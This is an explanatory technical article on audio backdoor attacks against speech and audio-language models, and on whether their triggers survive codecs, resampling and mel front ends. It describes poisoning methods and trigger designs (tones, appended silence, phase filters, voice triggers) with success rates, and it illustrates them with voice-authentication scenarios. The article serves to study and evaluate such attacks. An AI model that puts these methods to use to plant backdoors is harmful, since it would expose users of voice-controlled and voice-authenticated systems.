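# Do audio backdoor triggers survive codecs, resampling and speech front ends?

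## What happens to a recording before a speech model receives it?

A speech model is a neural network that takes recorded speech and returns the words, a command or the speaker's identity. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and that appears only when the input carries a trigger. The trigger may be a sound, a change to the signal or a property of a voice. Because the model learns from examples, an attacker can teach it a backdoor by planting altered examples in the training data, which is called poisoning. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a paper on triggers made from speech rhythm, uses "trigger" for what the samples contain and "backdoor" for what is stored in the model's weights (the numbers it adjusts in training).

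Speech passes through a microphone, usually a codec, often a network, and several pieces of software that clean, cut and convert it before it reaches the model. Most of these steps discard part of the signal. Whether a trigger survives depends on which property of the signal carries it and whether each step preserves that property.

### A tone that opens a door

Suppose a company trains a model to identify employees by voice, and the server-room door opens when the model identifies the speaker as the site manager. The training data are recordings labeled with each speaker's name. An attacker with access to them picks some recordings of other employees, adds a faint steady tone under the speech and changes the labels to the site manager's name. The model learns to identify speakers by voice from the unaltered recordings, but it also learns to associate the tone with the site manager, because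 only the tone predicts the label in the altered ones. It still identifies speakers correctly when there is no tone, so nobody at the company has a reason to investigate, but the door now opens for anyone who speaks while the tone plays.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced such an attack in *STEP*, a paper on detecting backdoors, by adding a fixed tone to 20% of the training data for a model that distinguishes 251 speakers. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, was 99.2%. Benign accuracy, the share of inputs without a trigger that the model handles correctly, fell by about half a percentage point. Some tone attacks need far less poisoned data. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021) achieved an attack success rate close to 100% on a model for single spoken commands after poisoning less than 1%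 of its training data.

The door's model performs speaker identification, which means picking one name from a fixed list. A bank needs speaker verification, which means checking whether a caller is the customer he or she claims to be. Verification is harder both to do and to attack. The customer first enrols by recording a few sentences. The model turns each recording into a list of numbers and averages the lists. On a later call, it turns the new recording into another list and accepts the caller if that list is similar enough to the average. The customer need not appear in the training data, so the attacker has no label for that customer to target.

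Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, first planted one tone in recordings of every training speaker. In three of four set-ups, the tone passed verification against at most 2.5% of enrolments. In the fourth it passed against 99.5%, but the model's ordinary error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%, which an owner would probably notice. Training for verification pushes recordings of different people apart, so a single tone cannot end up close to everybody. Zhai and colleagues then sorted the speakers into 20 groups of similar voices, gave each group its own tone and played all the tones in sequence. At least one tone passed against 45.0% to 63.5% of enrolments. The tones were 45 decibels below the loudest moments of the speech. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in energy, so the tones had about one thirty-thousandth of the energy of those moments.

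Poisoning attacks usually assume that the victim downloads the poisoned files and trains on them. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) describes an attacker who publishes a good collection of spoken robot instructions, including noisy versions that make a model more robust, and hides poisoned samples among them. The victim downloads the collection and uses it to adapt Whisper, OpenAI's open-source speech recognition model, to a laboratory vehicle.

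### Samples, frequencies, phase and frames

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. A digital recorder measures the pressure at regular intervals and stores each measurement, called a sample, as a number. The sampling rate is the number of samples per second. Speech recognition systems commonly use 16,000, while 44,100 is common for other audio.

The sampling rate limits which frequencies a recording can hold. A rate of f samples per second holds frequencies only up to f/2, because each cycle of a tone needs at least two samples, roughly one for the rise and one for the fall. Above that limit, different tones produce identical numbers. At 16,000 samples per second, for instance, a tone of 9,000 hertz (cycles per second) gives the same samples as one of 7,000 hertz:

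cos(2π · 9000 · n / 16000) = cos(2π · 7000 · n / 16000) for every whole number n.

A tone above half the sampling rate produces exactly the same samples as some lower tone, and no later step can distinguish the two. Well-designed equipment therefore filters out everything above half the rate before it samples or resamples. Koffas and colleagues used a trigger tone of 21,000 hertz, above the range of human hearing, which requires more than 42,000 samples per second. They chose 44,100, which allows frequencies up to 22,050 hertz. Their speech files had only 16,000 samples per second, so they first had to convert the whole collection to the higher rate.

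Any stretch of sound is also a sum of pure tones. The spectrum lists, for each frequency, how strong its tone is (the magnitude) and at which point of its cycle the tone starts (the phase). A faint steady tone shows up as a narrow spike in the magnitudes. Phase is less intuitive. Two recordings can have the same magnitudes and different phases, in which case their waveforms look different on a screen although a listener may notice little. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBack*, build a trigger on exactly this. Their filter ideally leaves every magnitude alone and adds a fixed amount to the phase at each frequency:

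output phase(ω) = input phase(ω) + filter phase(ω),

where ω stands for frequency. The practical effect is a tiny delay that differs from one frequency to the next. Engineers call it the group delay, and they compute it as the negative slope of the filter's phase, −dφ/dω.

Speech software cuts a recording into short overlapping frames and computes a spectrum for each, because a single spectrum for a whole sentence would blur its sounds together. Zhai et al. and Koffas et al. both use 25-millisecond frames that start every 10 milliseconds. A copy of Whisper's audio code on Hugging Face uses 400-sample frames that start every 160 samples, which at 16,000 samples per second gives the same timing. Because the frames overlap, a sound at the edge of one falls well inside another.

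A short trigger affects only a few frames. By calculation, a 20-millisecond tone touches four or five of the nearly one hundred frames in a one-second clip. Koffas and colleagues tested triggers lasting from 20 milliseconds to a full second and found that attack success rose with duration, which they attributed to the number of frames affected. Most speech models take as input a log-mel spectrogram, a table of sound energy by frame and frequency band, with the bands spaced on a scale modelled on hearing. Some models work directly on the waveform instead, including RawNet3, one of the three speaker models that Xiong and colleagues attacked.

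### Three routes to a model

Take one sentence, "I'd like to move two hundred pounds to my savings", and send it by three routes. In the first, a customer says it on the phone to a bank that checks voices. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, name HSBC, Chase and Navy Federal Credit Union among the institutions that used voice identification for their customers. Products differ in their details, but a typical order of steps is this:

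1. The microphone and its converter turn air pressure into samples, so that software can work on the sound.
2. Noise suppression reduces the parts of the signal that it classes as something other than speech, to make the voice clearer.
3. Band-limiting removes frequencies outside a chosen range, which leaves less to transmit.
4. A lossy codec compresses the sound and discards part of it for good, so that the call needs less capacity.
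5. The network carries the compressed data, and a decoder at the far end rebuilds a waveform for the bank's software.
6. Resampling changes the number of samples per second to the rate that the model requires.
7. Voice-activity detection marks which stretches contain speech, usually so that the software can drop the rest and save computation.
8. Feature extraction cuts what remains into frames and turns them into the table of energies that the model takes as input.

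The front end is all the processing between the recorded sound and the first layer of the neural network. A conventional telephone line uses 8,000 samples per second, so nothing above 4,000 hertz can reach the other end, whatever the handset picked up. In the attack that Guo and colleagues describe, the caller claims to be a bank customer and plays the trigger down the line, so the trigger goes through all of this processing. They estimated the channel's distortion in advance and built it into the trigger.

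The second route is a voice message, which the customer records in an app. The app compresses the recording and sends it as a file. On WhatsApp, Meta requires voice messages sent through its business interface to be Ogg files encoded with Opus, a lossy codec. Meta's sample data for an incoming recording made in the app shows the same format. Steps 1 to 4 still apply in some form, though the audio need not be limited to the telephone's narrow band. The receiving software then decodes the file, resamples it and prepares the model's input. If the business converts the message to another lossy format before passing it to a transcription service, the sound goes through lossy compression twice.

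An uploaded file can skip most of the early steps. OpenAI's *Create transcription*, a reference page for its transcription service, lists formats that include WAV, FLAC, MP3, M4A and Ogg. FLAC keeps every sample but MP3 does not, so the same triggered recording can arrive intact or altered depending on how the sender saved it. If the service's chunking setting is on automatic, the server first normalises loudness, which brings recordings to a similar level, and then uses voice-activity detection to choose where to cut the audio. Without the setting, it transcribes the file as a single block. Using detection to place cuts alters the audio less than using it to delete every pause.

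One of the available models is a version of Whisper, and the open-source release shows what a loader does at the last stage. According to Mintlify's *load audio*, a documentation page for that code, the loader decodes the file, mixes the channels down to one, resamples the audio, and writes each sample as a 16-bit whole number. It then divides each sample by 32,768 to bring the values between −1 and 1. Because the divisor is constant, a quiet recording stays quiet relative to a loud one, unlike with loudness normalisation. The software then processes the audio in 30-second pieces, each with 480,000 samples and 3,000 frames.

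### Families of triggers

The steps above do very different things to different triggers, and the reason lies in the property that carries each one.

| Trigger family | Property of the signal that carries it | Extent in time |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | Energy at a frequency above the range of hearing, about 20,000 hertz | A brief pulse or the whole recording |
| Added everyday sound | A pattern of energy over time and frequency, on top of or beside the speech | A fraction of a second or longer |
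| Inserted silence | A run of zero-valued samples, with its length and position | A few hundredths of a second |
| Phase change | Relative timing of the frequencies, with magnitudes nearly unchanged | The whole recording |
| Change of speed or loudness | Duration and rhythm of the speech sounds, or overall amplitude | The whole recording |
| Speaker's own voice | Characteristic pitch and timbre | Wherever the person speaks |

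The tone at the server-room door resembles the trigger in the first row, with its energy at one frequency, but that frequency is low enough to hear. Everyday sounds used as triggers are usually much louder. The trigger in *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) is a 220-millisecond typewriter click, set to match the average loudness of the speech data. One click at a random position was enough for most of the tasks tested, but for speech recognition the click had to repeat throughout the recording. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) uses several clicks, each tied to a different target speaker. It varies their energy in training from about half to about twice that of the speech, because an attacker in a real room cannot control the level precisely.

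*Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses silence as the trigger, so it adds no sound. The attack appends 600 zeros to the end of recordings with 16,000 samples per second, which comes to 37.5 milliseconds (the paper gives 0.03 seconds). Its success rate was above 99% in all four combinations of model and data set. The phase filter of Xiong and colleagues had a mean success rate of 97.0% over six combinations. Earlier phase attacks wrote the same phase values into every poisoned file, but this one applies the same filter to every file, so each output still depends on the original speech.

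*Hidden in the Noise* (2025) tests speed, loudness and accent as triggers in language models that accept audio. Loudness looks like the weakest trigger in the table. Wang and colleagues observe that audio models routinely normalise each recording, which cancels a change in overall amplitude. A loudness trigger should therefore work only where the front end doesn't normalise, though this is an inference from how normalisation works, not a test result.

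Unlike other triggers, a speaker's own voice doesn't have to be added to the input. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models to replace the transcript whenever one particular person spoke. They used only two minutes of real recordings of that person, plus synthetic copies of the voice. On new recordings of the target, the backdoor worked 90.2% of the time in a medium-sized Whisper and 97.0% in Nvidia's Parakeet. On other speakers, the false activation rate, which is the share of inputs without a trigger that still produce the attacker's output, was 1.7% for Whisper and zero for Parakeet. This attacker controls the fine-tuning, which is more access than a poisoned download gives. A front end can do little against such a trigger, because removing the voice's character would mean altering the speech itself.

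Researchers classify these families differently. Wang and colleagues distinguish additive, transformation and semantic triggers and count emotional tone of voice as semantic, whereas *Hidden in the Noise* counts it as additive. The middle column of the table is a better guide to whether a trigger will survive than either label.

### The training files and the live input

Processing can alter both the poisoned training files before the model learns from them and the triggered input when someone later uses the model. The two often go through different processing. In the bank scenario of Guo and colleagues, the poisoned data set travels as files on the internet, while the trigger arrives by telephone. In many experiments, neither leaves the computer. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* inserts its clicks directly into the waveform for both training and testing. Ye and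 colleagues also obtained their high success rate with digital files, and they write that playing the trigger through the air would need additional training.

If processing removes the trigger from the training files, the recordings keep their wrong labels but share no signal that the model could learn as a trigger. If it removes the trigger only from the live input, the backdoor remains in the model's weights but nothing activates it. Koffas and colleagues saw something close to the second case when they put a backdoored model on an Android phone and played the ultrasonic tone through home cinema speakers. In a silent room, the attack success rate stayed above 80% at distances up to a metre. When someone spoke at the same time, the tone was too weak to activate the backdoor, which was still in the model.

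In matched processing, the same front-end steps apply to both the poisoned training data and the triggered input. The model can then learn whatever remains of the trigger after those steps, even if it no longer resembles the original. A report that a trigger "survives MP3" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the training files, the test input or both were compressed.

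## How do you tell whether a trigger has survived?

Suppose researchers want to know whether the tone that opens the server-room door still works after a codec has compressed the recording. They need three rates, each measured with and without the codec. One is how often the model names the site manager when the tone has been added to a recording. They need the other two to interpret it, because it can be high even if the codec has removed the tone completely.

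### Three rates, before and after

Let f be the model, t the attacker's chosen output, T the operation that adds the trigger and P the processing step under test. Let C be a set of test clips without a trigger, and let N be the clips in C whose correct answer is something other than t. Then:

attack success rate = share of clips x in N for which f(P(T(x))) = t

false activation rate = share of clips x in N for which f(P(x)) = t

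benign accuracy = share of clips x in C for which f(P(x)) is the correct answer

The values before processing come from the same formulas without P. The first two formulas differ only in T, so the same clips go through the same codec into the same model, with and without the trigger.

N excludes the target's own clips because a good model names the site manager whenever the site manager speaks, with or without a trigger. Xiong and colleagues exclude them, as does *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), where ASR stands for attack success rate. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2024), which tests a system that detects triggered clips and filters the trigger out, does not seem to. For a model that recognises ten spoken digits, it reports that 9.38% of the filtered clips gave the target output and 91.32% gave the correct one. These add up to more than 100%, so either some clips count towards both rates or the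 rates come from different clips. If the target's clips are included and all ten digits are equally common, even a perfect model gives the target output 10% of the time after the trigger has been removed.

For transcripts, the result also depends on what counts as the attacker's output. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* and Krčo and colleagues both require an exact match with the planted phrase. Under that rule, a codec that makes the model get one word of the phrase wrong lowers the attack success rate as much as a codec that removes the trigger.

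### The default answer

Heavy compression or filtering can make speech unlike anything in the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports experiments in which predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best prediction a model could make without using its input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, that best prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data.

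Poisoning makes the target's name more common in the training labels. Suppose a dataset has 251 speakers with equal numbers of clips, and an attacker relabels 5% of all clips with the target's name. That name's share works out to about 5.4% of the clips, compared with about 0.4% for every other name, a factor of 14. If the codec damages speech so badly that the model can't distinguish speakers, the model will most likely default to the target, the site manager. The door may then open for almost any compressed recording, so the trigger can appear to have survived when it hasn't.

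Some networks give increasingly extreme outputs on unfamiliar inputs rather than a constant answer, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains. A constant answer is more likely when inputs have many dimensions and outputs must add up to one, and both are usually true of speech classifiers. The constant answer could still be a speaker other than the attacker's target, in which case the codec lowers the attack success rate.

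Krčo and colleagues found that unfamiliar speech can set off a backdoor. They also put their backdoor, which one person's voice activates, into Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that accepts audio. The model output the planted phrase for 0.34% of clips of other people's speech from a collection used in training, and for 26.12% of clips from FLEURS, a collection it had not trained on, with no trigger and no codec. They suspect that their fine-tuning had overwritten part of what the model learned earlier. Whisper and Parakeet, with the same kind of backdoor, had no false activations on either collection.

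The control is to put clips without the trigger through the same processing and count how many produce the target output, which gives the false activation rate after processing. Researchers often omit this control. For example, Xiong and colleagues report attack success above 96% after a filter that cut benign accuracy to below 14% on two models, but they did not count target outputs for filtered clips without the trigger.

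Benign accuracy can sometimes stand in for the control. A clip that the model answers correctly can't be a false activation, so the false activation rate is at most the share of wrong answers on N. If the model gets 94% of those clips right, at most 6% can be false activations, and an attack success rate of 95% must come mostly from the trigger. If it gets 14% right, up to 86% could be false activations. Xin and Lv filtered 1,000 clean clips and found that accuracy fell in the worst case from 96.90% to 60.44%, but they don't say how many of the wrong answers were the target.

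A low attack success rate also has to be compared with chance. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* combined a single part of a backdoored speech model with other parts trained on clean data. For two of the three parts, the attack success rates were 17.2% and 19.1% in a task with six emotions, where a random guess hits the target about 16.7% of the time. The paper counts both as failures. In transcription, the same combinations scored 0.0%, since a model is very unlikely to produce the planted sentence by accident. A 17% rate in transcription would therefore indicate a partly working backdoor, even though the same rate in the emotion task is about what chance would produce.

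### Correcting for false activations

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers compress 100 clips without the tone, and the model names the site manager for 80 of them. They add the tone to the same clips, compress them again, and the count rises to 92. The tone could only make a visible difference to the other 20 clips, and it changed 12 of them:

(0.92 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.60

So a reported success rate of 92% shrinks to 60% attributable to the trigger. In general, let S be the attack success rate after processing, F the false activation rate after processing and q the share of clips on which the trigger works. A clip gives the target output if the processing alone causes it or, failing that, if the trigger does:

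S = F + (1 − F) · q, and therefore q = (S − F) / (1 − F).

Toxicologists know this as Abbott's formula and use it to allow for insects that would have died without the insecticide.

The correction assumes that the trigger works equally often on the clips that default to the target and on the rest. Nobody can check this from the outputs, because the 80 clips give the same answer whether or not the trigger works on them. The assumption could easily be wrong. If the codec damages some clips more than others, the most damaged clips may be the most likely both to default to the site manager and to have lost the tone, in which case 60% is too high. The overall rate could be anywhere from 12%, if the tone works on none of the 80, to 92%, if it works on all of them. The formula also assumes that adding the tone never moves a clip away from the target.

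When F is close to 1, the correction is useless. With 98 false activations and 99 successes in 100 clips, a difference of one clip produces a corrected rate of 50%. Repeating the test with a different target or milder processing would be better.

*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found a similar problem in models that classify text. The trigger was a writing style, such as that of poetry or the Bible. Unpoisoned models gave the target label to 79% to 91% of the restyled texts, partly because restyling had changed the meaning of some of them. The paper therefore subtracts the unpoisoned model's rate from the poisoned model's. For one model that classifies film reviews, this reduced the rate from 93.35% to 13.90 percentage points. In the codec example, subtraction gives 12 points, which is how much the tone adds to the attacker's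 results, while the 60% estimates how often the tone works.

Shen and colleagues' control tests the same trigger on an unpoisoned model, so it catches triggers that act as ordinary distortion. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) applies the same check to a synthetic-speech trigger, which had little effect on the unpoisoned model. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) uses an older check, a "wrong key", meaning a trigger other than the planted one. The success rate should then be zero. If it isn't, the model may be reacting to anything unusual. Neither check isolates what the processing does to the backdoored model, so testing that model on a processed clip without a trigger is still necessary.

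### How many clips, and how many models?

Ninety successes in 100 clips don't establish a success rate of 90%, since another 100 clips would probably give a slightly different count. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p in n clips, its 95% limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a trigger succeeds on 90 of 100 clips, the calculated range for its true success rate is roughly 83% to 94%. For 9 of 10 clips the range is 60% to 98%, and for 900 of 1,000 it is 88% to 92%. The corrected figure in the codec example comes from only 20 clips, so its range is about 39% to 78%.

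Small samples are common when researchers play triggers through the air, because each recording takes time. Wang and colleagues played ten triggered clips for each attack and task to three phones in a meeting room. When the task was to identify the speaker, all ten worked on every phone, but ten out of ten is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. The phones recorded the same ten clips, so their combined results provide less information than 30 different clips would.

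Clips from the same person also tend to succeed or fail together. When Krčo and colleagues tested a large Whisper model on 320 clips from 16 people who shared the target's accent, all 22 false activations came from two people, so the number of people is a better guide to the size of that sample than the number of clips.

Testing more clips does not account for differences between models. Training is partly random because the software shuffles the data and the attacker may pick the poisoned clips at random, so two models trained by the same recipe can learn the backdoor to different degrees. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, repeated one image attack ten times against each of a range of defences. Accuracy on clean images was stable for most defences, but attack success fluctuated strongly for more than half of them, so stable accuracy does not show that the backdoor is stable. In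 speech, Krčo and colleagues saw a standard deviation of 49.0 percentage points between three training runs after they limited the audio to the telephone band. The interval for a single model covers only the choice of clips, so a test needs several models, each trained from a different random start. With only a few models, results are best reported separately, because an average of 50% could come from several mediocre backdoors or from a mixture of ones that work and ones that don't.

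### What a test has to report

"Survives compression" is too vague to be true or false. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) shows this for a related attack, which alters the input to manipulate a model that nobody has poisoned. A version built without compression in mind succeeded every time on uncompressed audio. Its success rate fell to 15% after the AAC codec at 64 kilobits per second and to zero after Opus at 32 or below. Someone who wants to repeat or compare a test on triggers needs to know:

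- the codec, the bitrate and the encoder (the program that does the compressing, with its version and settings), because two encoders can discard different parts of a recording at the same bitrate;
- the old and new sampling rates and the resampling filter, including where it starts to cut and how steeply, because with a poor filter a high tone can turn into a lower one instead of disappearing;
- the thresholds of any detector, such as how confident a voice-activity detector must be before it marks a stretch as speech, and how much audio the software keeps on either side;
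- the order of the steps, since each one works on what the previous one left;
- whether the training data went through the same processing, a different kind or none;
- the three rates before and after processing, with the number of clips, speakers and trained models behind them.

Published papers often omit even the basic rates. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them about images. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported attack success, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported accuracy on clean inputs. Most didn't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack. The review didn't count how often papers report codec, resampler or detector settings, and there seems to be no such count for speech.

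Individual speech papers suggest that the gaps in reporting are wide. Wang and colleagues list resampling and low-pass filtering among the distortions in their detector but give no sampling rates or cut-off frequencies. Krčo and colleagues report more of what a reader needs, giving both a false activation rate and a success rate for every kind of distortion. With added noise, these were 2.1% and 81.4%, so correcting for false activations would lower the success rate only to 81.0%. However, they mention distorting only the target's clips, so the other speakers' clips may not have gone through the same processing.

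## What does mel feature extraction keep of a trigger?

In many speech models, the last step of the front end converts the waveform into a log-mel spectrogram. Whisper converts each second of sound from 16,000 samples into 8,000 energy values, 80 for each of 100 frames. The model receives only these values, so a trigger must change some of them to activate a backdoor.

### From samples to energies

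Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced Whisper, used 80 mel filters on the usual 25-millisecond frames, at 16,000 samples per second. Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, a documentation page for the released code, lists the same settings and the order of operations. Write x for the samples, t for the number of the frame, k for a frequency and j for a mel filter:

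1. The software cuts out 400 samples and fades them in and out with a bell-shaped window w, because abrupt edges would add frequencies that the sound does not contain: y(t, n) = w(n) · x(160t + n), for n from 0 to 399.
2. A Fourier transform splits the frame into tones 40 hertz apart: Y(t, k) = Σₙ y(t, n) · e^(−2πikn/400). Each Y is a complex number, whose size is the tone's magnitude and whose angle is its phase.
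3. Squaring the size gives the energy of each tone and drops the angle: P(t, k) = |Y(t, k)|².
4. Each mel filter adds up the energies of neighbouring tones: E(t, j) = Σₖ H(j, k) · P(t, k). The weights H form a triangle that peaks at the filter's centre and reaches zero at the centres of the filters on either side.
5. The software takes the logarithm, L(t, j) = log₁₀ E(t, j), and then normalises the values.

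Squaring discards phase within each frame, and the mel filters discard detail between neighbouring frequencies. The logarithm is reversible, but it determines how much the trigger changes the model's input.

### A tone in a narrow filter and in a wide one

The mel scale imitates human hearing, which distinguishes low pitches more finely than high ones. A common formula for it is

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700),

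where f is the frequency in hertz. It puts 8,000 hertz at about 2,840 mel. Eighty overlapping triangles divide that range into 81 equal steps of about 35.1 mel. In hertz, the distance between neighbouring filters is approximately

Δf ≈ 35.1 · (700 + f) · ln(10) / 2595.

By this calculation, filters are about 28 hertz apart near 200 hertz and about 240 hertz apart near 7,000. Whisper uses a variant of the scale that is linear below 1,000 hertz and logarithmic above it, which gives spacings of about 37 and 269 hertz at the same frequencies. Later versions of Whisper have 128 filters instead of 80, according to *DiCoW* (2025), a paper that adapts Whisper to pick out one speaker among several. That narrows the calculated spacings to about 23 and 169 hertz.

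*Pmeta-TLA* (2026), a paper on planting several backdoors in one speech model, describes the triggers that Zhai and colleagues used as low-volume "one-hot-spectrum" noise, meaning sound with energy at a single frequency. Such a tone, like the faint steady one at the server-room door, raises the same few rows of the mel table in every frame. A tone near 200 hertz appears in several rows, because the window spreads even a perfect tone over three or four of the 40-hertz steps and the filters there are narrower than that spread. A tone near 7,000 hertz appears in one or two rows.

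The wide filters keep the tone but record its pitch less precisely. Tones of 7,000 and 7,050 hertz fall into the same two filters and differ only in how their energy divides between them. A wide filter also collects more background sound. If the background were equally strong at all frequencies, a tone near 7,000 hertz would by calculation share its filters with about four times as much background energy as one near 200 hertz. But speech usually has much less energy at 7,000 hertz, so the higher tone may still stand out more.

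### Quiet triggers and Whisper's floor

Because of the logarithm, a sound too faint to noticeably affect loud speech can still change the table considerably if it falls in a quiet moment. Suppose the energy in one filter is 10,000 units during a loud vowel and 1 unit in a pause, and a tone adds 100 units to both. The vowel's value rises only from 4.000 to 4.004, while the pause's rises from 0 to 2.004, about half the vowel's value.

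Many speaker models subtract each row's average over time to cancel the constant colouring a microphone adds. The tone in the example survives this step because it raised the row's values during the pause but not the vowel, so the row still has a smaller range than it would without the tone.

Whisper limits how quiet a value can be. Its code finds the largest L in the table and raises any value more than 8 below it to exactly 8 below. Since L is a base-10 logarithm of energy, this floor is 80 decibels below the loudest value, a factor of 100 million in energy. The code then adds 4 and divides by 4, so the results span at most 2 units. This agrees with the range of −1 to 1 that Radford and colleagues give. The documentation page gives a range of roughly 0 to 1, which cannot be right for a recording that uses the full 80 decibels.

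If both the trigger and the sound around it lie below the floor, the feature value is the same with and without the trigger, so Whisper cannot be trained to respond to that part of the trigger. The tones of Zhai and colleagues, 45 decibels below the loudest speech, would stay well above the floor. High tones come closer to the floor than equally loud low ones, because high-frequency filters are wider and Whisper scales filters down in proportion to their width. By calculation, the same tone gives a value 5 to 10 decibels lower near 7,000 hertz than near 200.

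The floor also depends on the loudest sound in the audio that the software processes at once. If a door slams 20 decibels above the speech, the floor rises to 60 decibels below the speech for the entire table. A trigger 65 decibels below the speech would then be lost, although it would survive in the same recording without the slam.

In an ordinary room, other sounds probably mask a trigger well before it is quiet enough for the floor to remove it. *FlowMur* (2023), which studies an attacker with limited knowledge of the training data, played its trigger alongside live speech at five volumes from 45 to 65 decibels. Attack success rose with volume and exceeded 90% only at 60 decibels and above. This evidence is indirect, because sound levels in a room can't be compared directly with the floor.

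Inserted silence is a run of zeros with no energy, so its values land exactly on the floor, where they look the same as any sound more than 80 decibels down. Ye and colleagues append 600 zeros, which is only long enough to fill one or two whole frames. Whisper's software pads short clips with zeros to 30 seconds, so adding 600 zeros to the end of a short clip would not change the model's input. Ye and colleagues attacked speaker models, which do not necessarily pad clips this way.

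### Overall volume

Multiplying every sample by a constant a multiplies every energy by a². In the table, this adds the same amount everywhere:

log₁₀(a² · E) = log₁₀ E + 2 · log₁₀ a.

Halving the amplitude lowers every L by about 0.60, or 0.15 after Whisper's scaling. Whisper's own normalisation does not remove this shift, because it never subtracts the average or the maximum. If software normalises loudness earlier, it divides the recording by its own level, and since that level also contains a, the constant cancels:

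a·x / level(a·x) = x / level(x).

A volume trigger then disappears completely, unless the recording was so loud that samples hit their maximum and distorted. Subtracting each row's average has the same effect. In *Hidden in the Noise*, volume triggers succeeded at most 6.2% of the time on the main benchmark, which is consistent with this arithmetic, though the experiment did not isolate the cause of the failure.

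The argument applies only to a constant change in volume. Xiong and colleagues tested an older trigger that makes a clip swell and fade three times, with its amplitude ranging from 0.3 to 2 times the original. Dividing the whole clip by one number cannot undo that, and the trigger succeeded in 61% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the data.

### How a phase trigger gets into a table without phase

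Mel feature extraction does remove some phase changes. Flipping the sign of every sample shifts the phase of every tone by half a cycle, but |−Y|² equals |Y|², so the mel table stays the same. A trigger that consists only of this sign flip could not activate a backdoor in a model that takes the mel table as input.

The filter of Xiong and colleagues does not change the magnitudes of the whole recording, but it can change the energies of short frames, because those depend on when the sound occurs. If one band of frequencies arrives late, part of its energy falls into a later frame.

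The trigger chains ten identical phase filters, which engineers call all-pass filters. They centre on 4,000 hertz. A setting called the pole radius, r = 0.9, controls how tightly the delay concentrates around that frequency. From the formula for the filter, the delay in samples is

τ(ω) = 10 · [(1 − r²)/(1 − 2r·cos(ω − ω₀) + r²) + (1 − r²)/(1 − 2r·cos(ω + ω₀) + r²)],

where ω₀ = π/2 stands for 4,000 hertz at 16,000 samples per second. At the centre, ω = ω₀, this simplifies to

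τ = 10 · [(1 + r)/(1 − r) + (1 − r)/(1 + r)] = 10 · (19 + 0.05) ≈ 190 samples.

The delay at the centre, near 4,000 hertz, is about 12 milliseconds, longer than the usual 10-millisecond step between frames. It falls to about 32 samples at 3,400 hertz and 4 at 2,000. The delay exceeds the frame step only within about 120 hertz of the centre, where mel filters lie about 150 hertz apart, so about two rows of the mel table near 4,000 hertz should lag behind the rest by about one frame. This explanation is an inference from the formula; Xiong and colleagues do not measure a lag in the features.

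Their tests on ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker model, are consistent with this. They gave a backdoored model 1,000 clips from speakers other than the target and tested the trigger's changes to phase and magnitude separately. The model identified 99.80% of the clips as the target when only the phase was altered, but only 0.30% when only the magnitude was altered, close to the 0.20% for untouched clips. A filter that reversed the phase change reduced the rate to 0.10%.

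ECAPA-TDNN normally receives no direct phase information. The version in *The Influence of Dataset Partitioning on Dysfluency Detection Systems* (2022), for instance, takes 80 cepstral coefficients, a compact rewriting of the log-mel values, from 25-millisecond frames every 10 milliseconds. Xiong and colleagues state that their version takes spectral features but give no frame settings. If those features contain no phase, the model could have responded to the trigger only if the trigger changed the energies. The network is also suited to detecting a lag. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) describes a design that builds on networks that process the recording frame by frame before condensing it into one description of the speaker. Such networks combine neighbouring frames, so they can compare the timing of different rows.

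More support comes from a test in which Xiong and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and varied the filter's pole radius and the number of chained filters separately. The middle column of this table adds the delay at 4,000 hertz, calculated from the formula above.

| Filter used on the test clips | Calculated delay | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.50 | 33 samples (2.1 ms) | 0.0% |
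| 2 filters | 38 samples (2.4 ms) | 0.6% |
| Radius 0.70 | 58 samples (3.7 ms) | 1.9% |
| 4 filters | 76 samples (4.8 ms) | 16.6% |
| Radius 0.80 | 91 samples (5.7 ms) | 39.2% |
| 6 filters | 114 samples (7.1 ms) | 67.9% |
| Radius 0.85 | 124 samples (7.8 ms) | 85.3% |
| 8 filters | 152 samples (9.5 ms) | 94.4% |
| As in training | 191 samples (11.9 ms) | 98.7% |
| 12 filters | 229 samples (14.3 ms) | 99.8% |
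| 14 filters | 267 samples (16.7 ms) | 99.9% |
| Radius 0.95 | 390 samples (24.4 ms) | 99.7% |
| Radius 0.98 | 990 samples (61.9 ms) | 95.7% |

Up to 267 samples, success rises with the delay regardless of which setting produced it, as expected if the model had learned the delay. Success does not jump when the delay reaches the 10-millisecond frame step, so that step is not a threshold. Frames overlap and fade at the edges, so a shorter delay already moves some energy from one frame to the next.

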